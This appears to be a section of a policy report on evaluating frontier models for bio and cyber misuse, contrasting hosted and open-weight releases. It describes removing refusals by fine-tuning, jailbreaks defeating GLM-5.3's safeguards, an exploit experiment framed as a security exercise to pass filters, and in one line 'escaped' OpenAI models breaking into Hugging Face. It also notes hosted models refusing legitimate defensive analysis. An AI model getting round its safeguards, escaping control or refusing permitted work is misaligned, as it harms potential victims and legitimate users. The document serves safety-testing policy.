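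Safeguard tests can find a problem that capability tests miss, as a more recent case shows. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested versions of Astra with and without various safeguards. Astra's biological capabilities had not jumped compared with earlier models. But when OpenAI switched off the separate filters, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Every version with the full public safeguards had always refused them, so the weakness would have mattered mainly if the filters failed.

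For a trailing developer of a hosted model, safeguard tests may therefore be the better use of limited money. They show whether an attacker can get the model's help, which can't be inferred from how far the model is behind the frontier. However, there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. A developer that relies on safeguard tests would have to publish the attacks it tried and their results in enough detail for outsiders to judge, while keeping working jailbreaks private.

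The developer still needs capability tests to decide how strong the safeguards should be. In the invented example, if a trailing model's help gives a 4% chance of success, its safeguards must block 95% of attempts to keep the added risk to no more than about 0.2 percentage points. If its help gives only a 0.5% chance, blocking 60% is enough. A developer that doesn't want to pay for the tests could assume the higher figure and build the stronger safeguards.

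Capability tests and safeguard tests also go out of date at different times. A developer can change a hosted model's filters overnight without changing the model, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The old capability results would still apply, but the developer would have to test the safeguards again.

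## How releasing the weights changes the argument

A developer that finds a weakness in a hosted model can add a filter, ban the accounts exploiting it or take the model offline. It can't do any of this to copies that other people have downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives this as the company's reason for treating the risks of open models differently.

| Protection | While the model is hosted | After the developer releases the weights |
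|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer can strengthen them | Anyone can train them away |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs and updates them | They work only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can spot misuse and cut people off | The developer cannot see what people do with their own copies |
| Withdrawal | The developer can take the model offline | The copies remain |

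Companies that rent out open models can still monitor their own customers, but an attacker can avoid them by running the model privately.

Releasing the weights also changes the most relevant baseline to the best open model already available, because leading hosted models may refuse to help an attacker. A developer well behind the frontier can still beat that baseline. Amazon's Ergo may be an example, because it outscored the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private software tasks. Those tasks don't establish whether Ergo is also the best open model at hacking, but if it were, it would give attackers more help without safeguards than they had before.

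### Why the tests have to come first

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model gives dangerous help, and that this help would cause $10 million of harm a month. These figures are invented.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| When the added harm stops | After 1 month, when the developer adds filters | After 6 months, when another open model offers the same help |
| Harm if the model is dangerous | $10 million | $60 million |
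| Average harm, given the 10% chance | $1 million | $6 million |

A $2 million test that would reliably detect the danger is worth its cost for the open model but not for the hosted one. The developer also has to run the test before releasing the weights, because after that it can use the result to warn defenders but can't undo the release.

The added harm ends after six months only because attackers could then get the same help elsewhere. A developer that expects a competitor to release an equally capable open model next week therefore has a much weaker reason to test. But if two developers each expect the other to release first, both can use this reasoning to skip the tests.

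Open models also need a wider safety margin. The developer cannot add safeguards when people find ways to get more capability out of the model, so a score just below a capability threshold is less reassuring for an open model than for a hosted one.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Both are now very old, but OpenAI's testing of the larger one is still a useful example. That model was weaker than OpenAI's hosted model o3, so the company could have cited o3 as a reason not to test it further.

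*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could. OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, it first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until the model refused almost none of them but kept its general abilities. It then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another on hacking challenges.

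One biology test shows why the extra training was necessary. The released model scored about 0% on long questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. A tester who used only the released version would have learned almost nothing about what the model knew.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss and human experts | Modified gpt-oss and o3 | Modified gpt-oss and other open models |
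|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Above the experts' 20% | Below | About the same |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Above 63%, a score that only a fifth of experts beat, but below the 80% that experts reached by majority answer | 1 point above | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Below the experts' 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
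| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below the 36.4% of a strong expert | Below | Above all three models tested |

SecureBio ran four more biology tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Extra training helped much less with hacking. The modified model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off alarms.

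The small gain in hacking may reflect OpenAI's training more than the model's limits. OpenAI's training used 264 challenges, none of which involved previously unknown flaws in real software. A year later, Z.ai more than doubled its model's exploitation scores between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without changing the base model. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but the comparison shows that additional training can add a lot of hacking ability.

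#### How OpenAI used marginal risk

OpenAI asked two questions. The first was whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to reach the company's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not achieved this. The second question, the only one about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI decided it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close.

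The decision therefore rested on both an absolute limit and a comparison with other models. Premise 4 of the argument for lighter testing uses that comparison much earlier, to decide whether to run the tests at all. A developer that asked only OpenAI's second question could have released a model above the High threshold if another open model was already above it.

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene once the weights were out. They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, since a series of open releases could move the best open model past a dangerous threshold even if no single release was a large step.

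The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, since OpenAI did not give the other open models the same extra training. But a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss, because OpenAI's data were limited and its software for running the model was simple. The study also did not measure uplift directly.

Before release, outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory protocols and a new test whose questions were not available online.

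A small developer could not afford to copy all of this. But removing refusals takes far less work than training a model to be as dangerous as possible, and it revealed most of what OpenAI learned from the long biology questions. A reasonable minimum would be for every developer that releases weights to test a version without refusals, and for a shared testing body to do the more expensive training for models near a threshold.

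### What later open releases have done

Meta's testers, like OpenAI's, train open-weight models further in the dangerous domain. Z.ai, by contrast, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and CAISI finished its assessment of the model 22 days after the weights came out.

The nonprofit SaferAI also evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that benchmark. So although Opus 4.7 is the more capable model, GLM-5.2 would have given more help to someone planning an attack. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos draws the same distinction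 between the most capable models and the riskiest ones.

Some of those refusals would also have frustrated legitimate researchers, so a refusal rate of zero is not always a fault. How far apart the two models are at hacking is uncertain because the benchmark was unfinished.

Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during the two-week delay before the weights were due. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who said that to their knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. It also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks.

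Only the last of these stays with the weights when someone downloads them, and it did not hold up well. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but others removed refusals from a related model without its help. About a week after Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) pointed to a public copy that, according to the group that modified it, no longer refused harmful requests. jyn estimated that the hardware to run the model costs $5,000 to $15,000.

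### Epoch's Firefox experiment

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and in the meantime attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test of whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in Firefox.

The model had only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. After an initial instruction, it worked without help and identified the security fixes itself, even though Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had described them as ordinary improvements (KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026)). For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it produced a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer.

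Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project, including preparation and early trials, cost more than $100,000, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably pay well over $1,000 for a first success. Epoch spent about the same amount on Chrome and failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

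No company's safeguards interrupted the work, including those on Z.ai's own service. The researchers had presented it as a security exercise, as a real attacker could. A customer of Z.ai's hosted service could therefore have carried out the same attack without the released weights. Z.ai can now tighten the safeguards on its own service, but people who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September can go on using it as before.

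The experiment measures what GLM-5.3 can do, which a developer's own tests should measure before release. Estimating marginal risk would also require running the same attacks with the best earlier open model. If that model also succeeded for $1,000, GLM-5.3 added little risk from these attacks. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

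### The case for open models

Defenders need capable models too, and hosted ones sometimes refuse to help them. When OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. Those models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall (2026) reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. The Next Web identifies that model as GLM-5.2, which had refused none of SaferAI's tasks.

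Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Most hospitals also lack the skills to use an open model well, which Hugging Face has as an AI company.

Open models help with privacy because organisations can run them on their own machines. A clinic could use gpt-oss-20b on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory without sending patients' records to anyone. OpenAI expected open models to be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter greatly. Researchers also benefit. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access to hosted models than those who study defence.

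Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest reason to have open models is to prevent power from becoming concentrated, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people, who could get them from developers elsewhere.

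These are good reasons to release models, but most of them give little reason to skip testing first. A GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had tested for three weeks before release would have served Hugging Face just as well. Stoica's point is an argument against withholding a model more than against testing it, since defenders benefit from knowing what is about to become available even if nobody can stop its release. The benefits of release count against testing mainly where the cost would stop a small developer from releasing anything, or where a long delay would leave defenders without a tool they need.

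### Acceleration or step change

Nathan Lambert went further in early October, questioning how much harm even a very capable open model would do. He was responding to warnings about Claude Mythos Preview. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic had said the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies and public safety.

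Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had now put this to the test. He argued that if Mythos had leaked in April, there would clearly have been more security incidents, but they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends, not a step change. He thought the people warning about open models had made a falsifiable prediction, and he expected it to be wrong.

When readers objected that few people in AI safety had predicted a true disaster, he cited Wiblin's remark and others. After the rush of serious flaws in "Black October", he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry makes and maintains software, and he gave some credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought Epoch's experiment showed why harm is hard to cause. An attacker with a working Firefox exploit must also get people to visit the page hosting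 it, and must then do something with what the exploit steals.

Lambert's argument is much stronger against banning open models than against having developers test them. Even if he is right, an acceleration can be costly enough to justify testing. Suppose cyberattacks cost the world $10 billion a year, growing by 30% a year, and an open release brings that growth forward by five months. Losses over the next year would be about 12% higher (1.3^(5/12) ≈ 1.12), or roughly $1.2 billion. A $2 million assessment would be worth its cost if it had even a 0.2% chance of preventing this increase.

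### What the record of harm shows

Donweb's *GLM-5.3* notes that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The same post reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If a model this capable could cripple essential systems within weeks of its release, somebody would have noticed, so the absence of publicly attributed attacks is evidence against the most alarming forecasts.

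A lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence about less visible harm. Anthropic can report that it blocked hackers because it sees what they ask Claude, but Z.ai receives no record of what someone asks GLM-5.3 when running it at home. Investigators may find a break-in without learning which model, if any, the attacker used.

Suppose that, before checking for reports, someone saw a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 had contributed to a serious attack by early October. If investigators would have publicly traced such an attack to the model one time in five, the lack of any report lowers that chance to 44%. If they would have traced it nine times in ten, the chance falls to 9%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how often investigators publicly trace attacks to the open models involved, which nobody has measured.

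Black October is just as hard to interpret. A newly disclosed flaw endangers anyone who has not installed the fix, but the disclosure may also mean that a defender found the flaw first. Lambert sees the strain on emergency cyber teams as a sign that the system is working. Defenders and attackers also use hosted models, so a rise in disclosures cannot be attributed to open models.

Past harm is even weaker evidence about biological risk, where the main fear is a rare catastrophe. If open models created a 2% chance of one each year, three years without a catastrophe would still be 94% likely. Testing what the model can do is therefore much more informative than waiting to see what happens.

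### Whether the best open model needs the most testing

The best open model in a dangerous domain sets the level of help that anyone can get without safeguards. If there are only enough specialists to test one new open model thoroughly, they should test one that might raise that level.

Other developers also rely on assumptions about what the best open model can do. The developer of a weaker hosted model can argue that its model adds little risk because the open model already gives better help with dangerous tasks. If nobody has tested the open model properly, that argument may be wrong for every company that uses it. Proper testing would give them all a reliable baseline, which is a good reason for governments or an industry fund to share the cost.

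A developer cannot tell from the scores of the released versions whether its model is the best open one. In a hypothetical example, model A scores 60 on a biology test and model B scores 55. After the same extra training, A rises to 62 and B to 68. B would need the heavier testing, although it looked weaker at first. Each developer would have to remove its model's refusals and run at least the lighter tests before anyone could decide which model needs the heavier ones.

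The cost of running a model matters too. For people who could never run the largest open models privately, a somewhat weaker model that runs on a $10,000 machine is the best open model available, and it may put dangerous help within their reach.

The existence of a stronger open model is also a poor reason to exempt a weaker one if the stronger model is itself dangerous. The weaker model might still cross a capability threshold, and it would remain available if hosting companies agreed to drop the stronger one. An open developer should therefore face full testing in a domain if its modified model either beats the best existing open model or comes close to a fixed threshold.

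A model's rank can also change during testing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but partway through, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the modified gpt-oss in biology. Those releases made gpt-oss look like it would add less risk, though its capabilities had not changed. If only the best open model had to undergo full testing, a developer could avoid it by waiting for a competitor to release something slightly better.
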